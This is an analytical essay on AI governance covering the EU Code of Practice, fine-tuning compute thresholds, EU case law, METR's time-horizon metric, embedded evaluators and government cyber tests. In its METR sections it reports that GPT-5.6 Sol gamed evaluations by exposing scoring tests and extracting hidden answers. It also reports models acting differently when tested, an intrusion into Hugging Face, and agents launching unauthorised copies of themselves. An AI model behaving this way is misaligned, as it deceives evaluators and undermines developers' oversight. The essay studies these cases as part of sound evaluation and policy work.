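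The developer first writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office access to it, then identifies the model's risks. Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer must include cyber offence even if it considers the danger remote, whereas OpenAI left persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework.

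Next the developer analyses each risk. For cyber offence it would gather existing research, test the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, model how an attacker might use that ability, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Outside evaluators must normally test the model for the four listed risks too. The developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. CSIS notes that the Act, which is the Code's legal basis, doesn't mandate outside evaluation.

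The developer then compares the results with risk tiers it has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, it must strengthen the safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess the risk again. Finally, it explains its decision in a report on the model, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time of release.

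These steps turn a vague duty into a procedure that engineers can schedule. Officials can check whether the developer assessed manipulation, used outside evaluators and defined a tier above the model's current level. The missing tiers for harmful manipulation in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are hard to reconcile with the Code, and the AI Office can demand an explanation directly from OpenAI.

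The Code still leaves its most important term undefined. Each developer decides where one risk tier ends and the next begins, and which level of risk is acceptable. Two signatories could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same model, as two companies could under the Seoul commitments. Under the Code, however, the AI Office sees the developer's reasoning and can reject it. The Commission, rather than the developer, makes the first official decision on whether the developer met Article 55, subject to final review by the EU's courts.

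The state of the science probably explains the Code's open thresholds as much as lobbying does. No accepted method exists for turning a score on a hacking test into a probability of damage. A number fixed in 2025 might have been easy for developers to meet a year later, or might have forced them to treat harmless models as dangerous. CSIS describes governments and companies converging on the same four elements: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It finds much less agreement on definitions and scope. The Code's procedure is likewise far more settled than its limits.

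### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission also publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act. These are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. One passage, which affects thousands of businesses, explains whether a company that further trains another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model, with duties of its own.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider, and the Digital Omnibus did not add one. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, only a significant change should make the company a provider. The indicative criterion is whether the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

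If a company that fine-tunes a model does not know that original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed number. This is one-third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and one-third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. The table applies the criterion to four invented cases.

| Original training compute | Compute used to modify the model | Threshold | Is the modifier a provider? |
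|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴, known | 5 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 6 × 10²⁴, known | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | Yes, of a general-purpose model |
| 3 × 10²⁵, known | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 3 × 10²⁵, unknown to the modifier | 5 × 10²⁴ | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes, of a model with systemic risk |

The first case is typical of a business adapting a model to its own documents. It uses less than 1 percent of the original compute, far below the threshold. In the second case, the company adds training equal to half the original, so it becomes a provider, but its documentation duties cover only the modification. When it published the guidelines, the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach the threshold.

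The last two rows describe the same modification of the same model. They differ only in what the modifier knows, but that difference is enough to trigger the full set of duties for systemic risk. This result is strange, but it gives companies a reason to ask the original developer for the figure.

A more serious objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards against weapons requests may need very little extra training. That person would not be a provider under the one-third criterion, although the change could matter more than a large training run that improved the model's Portuguese. The Commission can reply that the criterion is only indicative and that companies need something they can calculate before they start. That is fair, but businesses will then rely on the number most in the cases where it is the worst guide to risk.

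### How EU courts treat documents like these

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on non-binding texts for decades, and those rulings suggest how far companies can rely on the guidelines and the Code.

In *Grimaldi* (1989), an Italian who had worked in Belgium wanted compensation for a hand condition that was not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases. He relied on two Commission recommendations from the 1960s. The Court held that recommendations could not give him enforceable rights. National judges still had to consider them when deciding a case, especially if the recommendations helped to interpret national measures or supplemented binding EU rules, but could rule against Grimaldi after doing so.

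By analogy, a national judge hearing a damages claim against a developer should probably consider the Commission's guidelines on what the Act means. The analogy is weaker for the Code, because independent experts wrote it and it is not a formal Commission recommendation. However, the Code does supplement binding rules, one of the situations the Court singled out.

*Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) concerned an authority's duty to follow its own published policy. The Commission had fined a cartel of district-heating pipe makers, calculating the fines under guidelines it published after most of the conduct. The Court held that such guidelines are not rules of law that an authority must always observe, but that the Commission limits its own discretion by publishing them. It cannot depart from them in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment, and a departure may also violate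 legitimate expectations.

A company whose modification used 20 percent of the original compute could rely on this ruling. If the Commission treated that company as a provider but left similar companies alone, the Commission would have to explain why the indicative criterion did not apply. The ruling also gives some force to the Commission's statement that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. A signatory that followed the Code could object if the Commission fined it, without explanation, for not doing something the Code did not require. The signatory might therefore indirectly get part of the protection that a presumption of conformity would have given it.

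That protection binds the Commission but not the Court, which can decide that the Commission misread the Act in its guidelines. The Court also rejected the pipe makers' argument against applying the Commission's new, harsher guidelines to them, finding that they could have foreseen a change in fining policy. Developers therefore cannot count on today's guidelines lasting.

Harmonised standards have a firmer status. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued a supplier after crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell, caused the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre to crack. The contract called for stone that met a standard based on a harmonised European one. The Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the harmonised standard because the standard formed part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. The Court pointed to the Commission's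 role in requesting and supervising the work and to the legal effects of citing the standard in the Official Journal.

The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the stone was of merchantable quality under national sales law. An AI developer that met a harmonised standard might similarly have a defence against the Commission but still lose a lawsuit brought by someone its model had harmed.

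In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest in disclosure existed, since the standards were part of EU law and people need to be able to find out what the law is. The Code, by contrast, is already free for anyone to download.

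The Code probably doesn't form part of EU law in this sense. The Commission organised the drafting and assessed the result, much as it does with a standard, but compliance creates no presumption of conformity, and the legislature has now stated that the Code's legal effect is limited. Judges will still have to interpret the Code when they review fines. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. If the Commission has to take Code commitments into account when setting a fine, a court reviewing that fine has to work out what those commitments required.

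### The Code and the standards compared

The table sets out how the two instruments differ in practice.

| | Code of Practice | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Drafting began in September 2024 and finished in July 2025 | The Commission requested AI standards in May 2023 and expected the first ones in 2026 |
| Participation | Nearly 1,000 stakeholders commented, and independent experts wrote the text | Experts join through national standards bodies, while Commission officials attend as observers |
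| Precision | Detailed on procedure, open on acceptable risk | Technical specifications, with an annex linking each clause to the law |
| Revision | The AI Office encourages updates, and the Commission assesses adequacy | Standards bodies revise the text, and the Commission reviews it before citing it |
| Judicial review | Mainly indirect, through a challenge to a fine or another decision | The Court of Justice can interpret the standard itself |

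The Code was also late, but it arrived considerably sooner than the harmonised standards. It came out on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on schedule three weeks later.

The standards being prepared cover a different part of the Act, its rules for high-risk systems such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, and the Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for systems such as recruitment tools and to August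 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The legislature's stated reasons included the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Harmonised standards are not formally required for compliance with the Act, but legislators considered the lack of them serious enough to delay binding duties by more than a year. The delay is evidence of how much companies and officials depend on formally voluntary documents. It also shows a drawback of primary standard-setting, since a legislature that relies on a standards body to complete its rules gives that body some control over when those rules begin.

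The standards process filters out texts that look suitable but do not match the law. For example, the Commission concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO 42001, which OpenAI cites in its Frontier Governance Framework, do not fit the quality management system required by the Act. It asked for a new standard, and following ISO 42001 gives a company no presumption of conformity.

Participation is harder to judge. The Code's drafters heard from academics, developers, safety experts, governments and civil society groups. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, but civil society and independent experts "may support the process". The companies that the Code addresses therefore have a more secure place in the drafting. In standards work, a small charity or university can struggle to send someone to technical meetings for several years. The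 Commission tries to reduce this problem with grants, including one programme that has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts.

Both processes let companies influence their own rules, but neither gives a single company the power that Anthropic has over its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google, for example, cannot rewrite the Code by itself. It can only refuse to sign a future version or argue for a change that its competitors, officials and critics will also discuss. A developer can still revise the safety framework it writes under the Code, including the thresholds, but must justify the changes to the AI Office.

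The recent amendment slightly weakened judicial review of the Code. If the Commission had approved the Code through an implementing act, a company or government with a sufficient interest could have asked the EU's courts to annul that act. An assessment of adequacy is much harder to challenge, because actions for annulment are available only against measures with binding legal effects. A company that thinks the Code exceeds the Act may therefore have to wait for the Commission to act against it before it can go to court. The legislature presented the change as simplification, and an implementing act may well have been unnecessary for such a lightly binding text, but the Code has considerable practical force and there is now no easy way to challenge it in court.

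The Commission can also replace voluntary detail with its own rules. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may adopt common rules for meeting Articles 53 and 55. It can also adopt common specifications, which the European Commission's *Article 41* page describes as a fallback when the standards bodies reject a request, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable. Common specifications would create a presumption of conformity for general-purpose models, as a harmonised standard does, and a provider that did not follow them would have to justify an equivalent alternative. Companies therefore had a reason to help with the Code even if they disliked it, because officials might otherwise have written the rules without them.

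The legislature meant the Code to be temporary. Recital 117 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls codes a "central tool" for compliance, but Article 53 allows providers to rely on them only until a harmonised standard is published. No such standard is close. Current work concerns high-risk systems, as does the additional request to the standards bodies required by the Digital Omnibus. Experts also do not agree on what level of risk is acceptable, a problem that the Code's drafters could not solve and that a standard on dangerous capabilities would face too. The first attempt at such a standard might take most of its content from the Code, which would give some of the Code's wording the legal weight it now lacks.

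### Signatures, refusals and the first months of enforcement

About two dozen companies had signed the Code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the scope of the Act.

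Meta's complaint has some basis. For example, the Code's requirement for outside evaluators does not appear in Article 55. The Code's defenders can answer that Article 55 requires evaluation to reflect the state of the art, that outside testing is part of good practice, and that Meta remained free to use a different method. Meta's refusal shows that a large company could reject the Code and still do business in Europe, but Meta still had to comply with the Act.

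The signatures are weaker evidence of the Code's authority than they appear. Most of the large developers already had safety frameworks and had made similar promises at Seoul, so signing required little new work, and they could expect an easier relationship with the regulator in return. Mistral is a more interesting case because it had made the Seoul promise but METR's index listed no framework from it. By signing the Code, it made much the same promise again, for any model with systemic risk, to an office that can demand to see the framework.

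Better evidence would be a signatory that delayed or changed a model against its own preference because of the Code. The Commission could not impose fines during the first year, so companies had little to fear from an honest disagreement over the wording. Its position has been stronger since 2 August 2026, but the Act still limits which models it can pursue. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. These include Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose late safety report led to the dispute over Google's Seoul promises.

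A first fine is also unlikely to come quickly. The Commission has to gather evidence, send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond, and the provider can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice. Until a case has gone through those stages, nobody will know how much a commitment in the Code affects the size of a fine.

The early stages may be hard to see from outside. The Digital Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish decisions on non-compliance and binding commitments, with the names of the parties, when it acts against an AI system under its new powers. For fines on model providers, Article 101 does not require publication, only that the AI Board be informed as appropriate. Requests for information can stay between the Commission and the company. A developer might therefore change its tests or strengthen its safeguards after a letter from the Commission without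 the public learning that the Code played a part.

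## METR's time horizon and the standing of a private evaluator

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should bring in outside evaluators for the most serious risks, and only a few small organisations do this work. The best known is METR, the non-profit that indexes the companies' safety frameworks. It grew out of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and has been independent since late 2023. No legislature has given it power over AI developers, but the *New York Times* has called it "the world's informal A.I. umpire", as Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Much of its fame comes from one measure, the time horizon.

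### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs, not the time the model takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One task, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a human three seconds. Another, making a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

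METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed them on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers recorded every attempt as a success or failure.

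Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. The researchers describe this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and h is the model's horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks lengthen. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) = 1/2, so the model has a 50 percent chance of completing the task. The values of h and β are the ones that best fit the recorded successes and failures.

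Suppose the best fit for a hypothetical model is h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, using base-2 logarithms. A 30-minute task is half as long as the horizon, so the logarithms differ by 1 and the model's chance of success is σ(0.6), or 65 percent. The same calculation gives the other values in the table.

| Time a skilled human needs | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
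| Model's predicted chance of success | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

This model's 80% horizon is only 12 minutes. The real models in the study showed a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They were more confident in this trend than in the figure for any one model. One of the paper's main authors explained why in a January 2026 note (METR 2026). METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty, and the author had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. The same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer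 by sight.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them with work for a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can take over any two hours of an employee's day.

The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique by an outside researcher, cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR estimated at 59 minutes. The model succeeded on roughly 60 percent of tasks that took one to two hours, which suggests a longer horizon, but it failed every task of two to four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are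 almost equally hard for AI models. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Who relies on the number

Nguyen and Fithian report that the *New York Times* has compared METR's time horizon chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, lists the horizons among its benchmarks and takes the figures directly from METR's analysis. Nguyen and Fithian add that the chart helped start the campaign to slow AI development, and that the campaign's supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

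Forecasters depend on METR's time horizon more than anyone else does. The METR author's note describes how a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures group extends the trend to estimate when AI will automate programming. The estimate ranges from 2028 to 2050 depending on one assumption about how fast the trend accelerates, and METR's data can barely constrain that assumption.

METR itself uses the time horizon when it evaluates models for developers. It concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on earlier models, partly because the model's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was in line with the trend. METR hopes governments will use its work too. In a progress report, METR (2025) stated that its research would feed directly into "company risk management and government risk tracking". Its president gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026.

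The main laws and frameworks do not use METR's time horizon as a threshold. California's SB 53 leaves thresholds to developers, and the EU's AI Act bases its threshold on computing operations. Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds for automated research by how much a model speeds up or takes over the work. Anthropic's October 2024 policy came close to using the horizon, with an early-warning checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks, but the company chose its own tests for the checkpoint. A developer can therefore release a model with a very long horizon, or one that METR has never measured, without breaking these rules.

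METR's time horizon therefore influences developers but has no practical authority over them. Some researchers, however, do follow METR's instructions for using it because they come from METR. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In one small case of deference, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents, extends METR's trend to tasks that take a human a full working year but leaves out every model with a horizon above 16 hours because METR's fitting rule excludes them.

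### GPT-5.6 Sol and the rule on cheating

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face the following month. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. On one task it hid code in its trial submissions to expose the tests METR would use to score it. On another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

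Someone has to decide how to score such attempts. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if METR discards those attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Only the first result puts the task beyond the model's 50% horizon. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to test a model like Sol, so a handful of these scoring decisions can move the whole curve.

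A reader's conclusion about Sol depends on which rule is used. With a time horizon of 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. A horizon of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, would have put it far ahead of every other model.

None of the three rules is neutral. METR's usual rule can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats may also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the cheating as success instead measures whether the model can get a passing score by any means. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why that interval is so wide. METR added that its prompts and the wording of its instructions can also affect how much a model cheats.

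METR disclosed all of this and wrote that it did not consider any of the figures "a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities". It still concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but outsiders cannot check the part that rests on OpenAI's scores, and a long-term trend is least helpful for identifying a model that departs from it.

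METR's policy is to add a public model to its chart once it has an estimate it is confident in. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the last addition was Claude Mythos in May 2026. So by the time senators were asking about the strongest models, the chart had little information about them.

### Reviewing what developers write about their own risks

METR's other work depends less on statistics than on what a company lets it see and publish. Its first evaluations, of GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, were informal trials under non-disclosure agreements. METR later corrected people who called it an auditor, saying that nobody should consider either model "audited" because METR had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation and had no right to tell the public what it found.

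Some of those limits were still in place three years later. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published summary. METR says there was an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But it also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that evaluators with early access to GPT-5 also needed OpenAI's approval to publish, while those who tested the released model on their own could publish freely.

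Anthropic has given METR more material. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak. It worried in particular that the model behaved better when it recognised a test. Anthropic sent a revised report during the review, and METR published its assessment of both versions.

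METR's next review was harsher. Anthropic's report had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of people who used the model. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey's sample was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own later tests and because no one had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research.

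Anthropic invited this criticism, so it wanted more than praise, and METR expected it to revise the public report. But neither review could have stopped a release. Opus 4.6 was already on sale, and METR said in March that its confidence rested partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence that Anthropic could supply only by releasing the model first.

Anthropic also chose to have these reviews. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request one since April, but the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 risk report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR published reviews of two sections of that report anyway, in October and November.

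In spring 2026 METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for the risk that AI agents working inside a developer might start running copies of themselves without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them hard to shut down. METR thanked the four companies for more access and more editorial independence than it had in earlier work.

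METR accepts no payment for these evaluations and reviews, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. This makes it less dependent on developers than a paid auditor would be, though it does accept free model access and usage, which developers could withdraw. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on particular models, twelve of which METR wrote in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek or Qwen models, which are Chinese and which anyone can download. For the leading American models, a useful evaluation has usually needed the developer's help.

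### The pledge of "employee-like" access

Evaluators had long complained that they saw models too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. METR had made a related point about Sol, that a developer might train a model until it merely stops getting caught, and that an outsider who tests only the final version cannot tell whether that has happened.

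In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September and spoke of "employee-like access". At the end of the month the leading American developers signed a voluntary White House accord in which they agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

"Employee-like" is vague, since a new salesperson and a head of safety research see very different things. Each company has had to define it, and their definitions differ.

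Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. METR's team of six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic has no veto over what the team publishes (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). That removes the restriction that METR had to disclose in the Sol evaluation. Six people may not be enough, however. One security consultant said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

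Anthropic's other choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, looks weaker. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. But Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should evaluate that developer.

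OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, and each has a narrower task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It also expects to test the company's monitoring systems again. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce, another non-profit, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. The start-up Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

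Under the terms of Apollo's access, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a finding, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. It is a real protection because readers will at least know where the gaps are.

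Critics said this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, a co-author of the time-horizon paper who now runs the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not the pledge.

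Access to employees was already contentious. Before the contracts were ready, OpenAI had dismissed three staff members for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, and if they are, a right to interview staff is of little use, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

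Both companies changed what they do within about two months of the pledges, faster than under any of the laws, but it is harder to tell whether the pledges were the cause. They came after a serious incident and under political pressure, and the companies might have offered something similar without the pledges. Altman's promise does seem to work as a standard in one respect, because critics treat OpenAI's narrower programme as a failure to keep it, though OpenAI has so far tolerated that criticism.

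### Whether private experts need a mandate

METR decides which tasks count, whose completion times serve as the human baseline, and when a model's clever trick counts as a failure. Those choices shape what senators, investors and journalists believe about AI, though nobody elected METR. A developer or a member of the public who disagrees has no right to a hearing. The people making the choices also come from a small field in which evaluators and developers hire from each other. One co-author was at Anthropic by the time the time-horizon paper appeared.

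METR's defenders can answer that it only supplies evidence and cannot order a company to do anything. It has repeatedly told people not to mistake it for an auditor. It also publishes its data and code, so Nguyen and Fithian didn't need its permission to recalculate every horizon and propose a better method, which is how science is supposed to deal with a disputed measurement. Without METR, developers would probably assess themselves for now.

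This answer is convincing for the time horizon, as long as people use the time horizon as a research finding. The answer fits some of METR's other work less well. When METR concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, it was applying a rule to a case, much as a judge would, though OpenAI was free to disagree. METR also proposes norms for how developers should investigate internal incidents and what evidence they should share with the public. That is not improper, since campaigners and trade associations routinely make such proposals, and a proposal needs no mandate until someone has to follow it.

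Credit rating agencies show how that can change. They long maintained that their ratings were only opinions. But in 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began using recognised agencies' ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold, and other regulators followed. A private firm's opinion then had legal consequences for people who had never agreed to it. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules.

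A legislature could do the same with the time horizon. Suppose a law required special safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, as measured by METR. Sol would have been exempt under METR's usual rule on cheating, which put its horizon at 11.3 hours, but covered under either of the other two rules. A choice that METR made for research purposes would have decided a company's legal obligations. Lawmakers who wanted to use the number would need to choose the rule on cheating themselves, or at least give developers and the public a way to challenge METR's choice.

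## Government test reports from the UK and US institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models. They publish under a government's name, but they have no more power than private evaluators such as METR to make a developer hand over a model or change one.

### Access by agreement

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Parliament has not given it statutory powers. CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency within the US Commerce Department. Both can test a model that is already on sale or free to download, much as an outside researcher could, but they need the developer's consent to test one before release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to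 listen to CAISI, and that Congress has not written its role into law.

Most leading American developers have agreed to cooperate with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. CAISI said then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. This access is valuable because an ordinary customer who asks a model to plan an attack may learn only that it refuses. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). But CAISI said the agreements' purposes include "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that dislikes a finding can leave its model unchanged.

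The AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* before February 2025, while it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The paper says the science of evaluation is too new for a tester to certify that a system is safe. It describes AISI's job as checking companies' claims, giving developers feedback and preparing the government for new risks. AISI also hoped to set capability thresholds and define in advance which test results would count as crossing them. It applied no such threshold in its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, so readers had to decide for themselves how alarming the results were.

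### The Mythos Preview tests

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* within days. The hardest test the model passed was an attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network, explores it, moves from machine to machine and tries to take over all of it. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

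In May AISI published results for a newer version of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table also includes Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that contains industrial equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones, completed runs | Cooling Tower, completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview, April report | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May report | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

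With only ten runs for each version of Mythos Preview, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five if the two were equally good (given nine successes in twenty runs). The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely. The average number of steps completed also reflects partial progress, which the count of complete attacks leaves out. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

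AISI noted that the simulated networks had no staff defending them and lacked common security tools, and that the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

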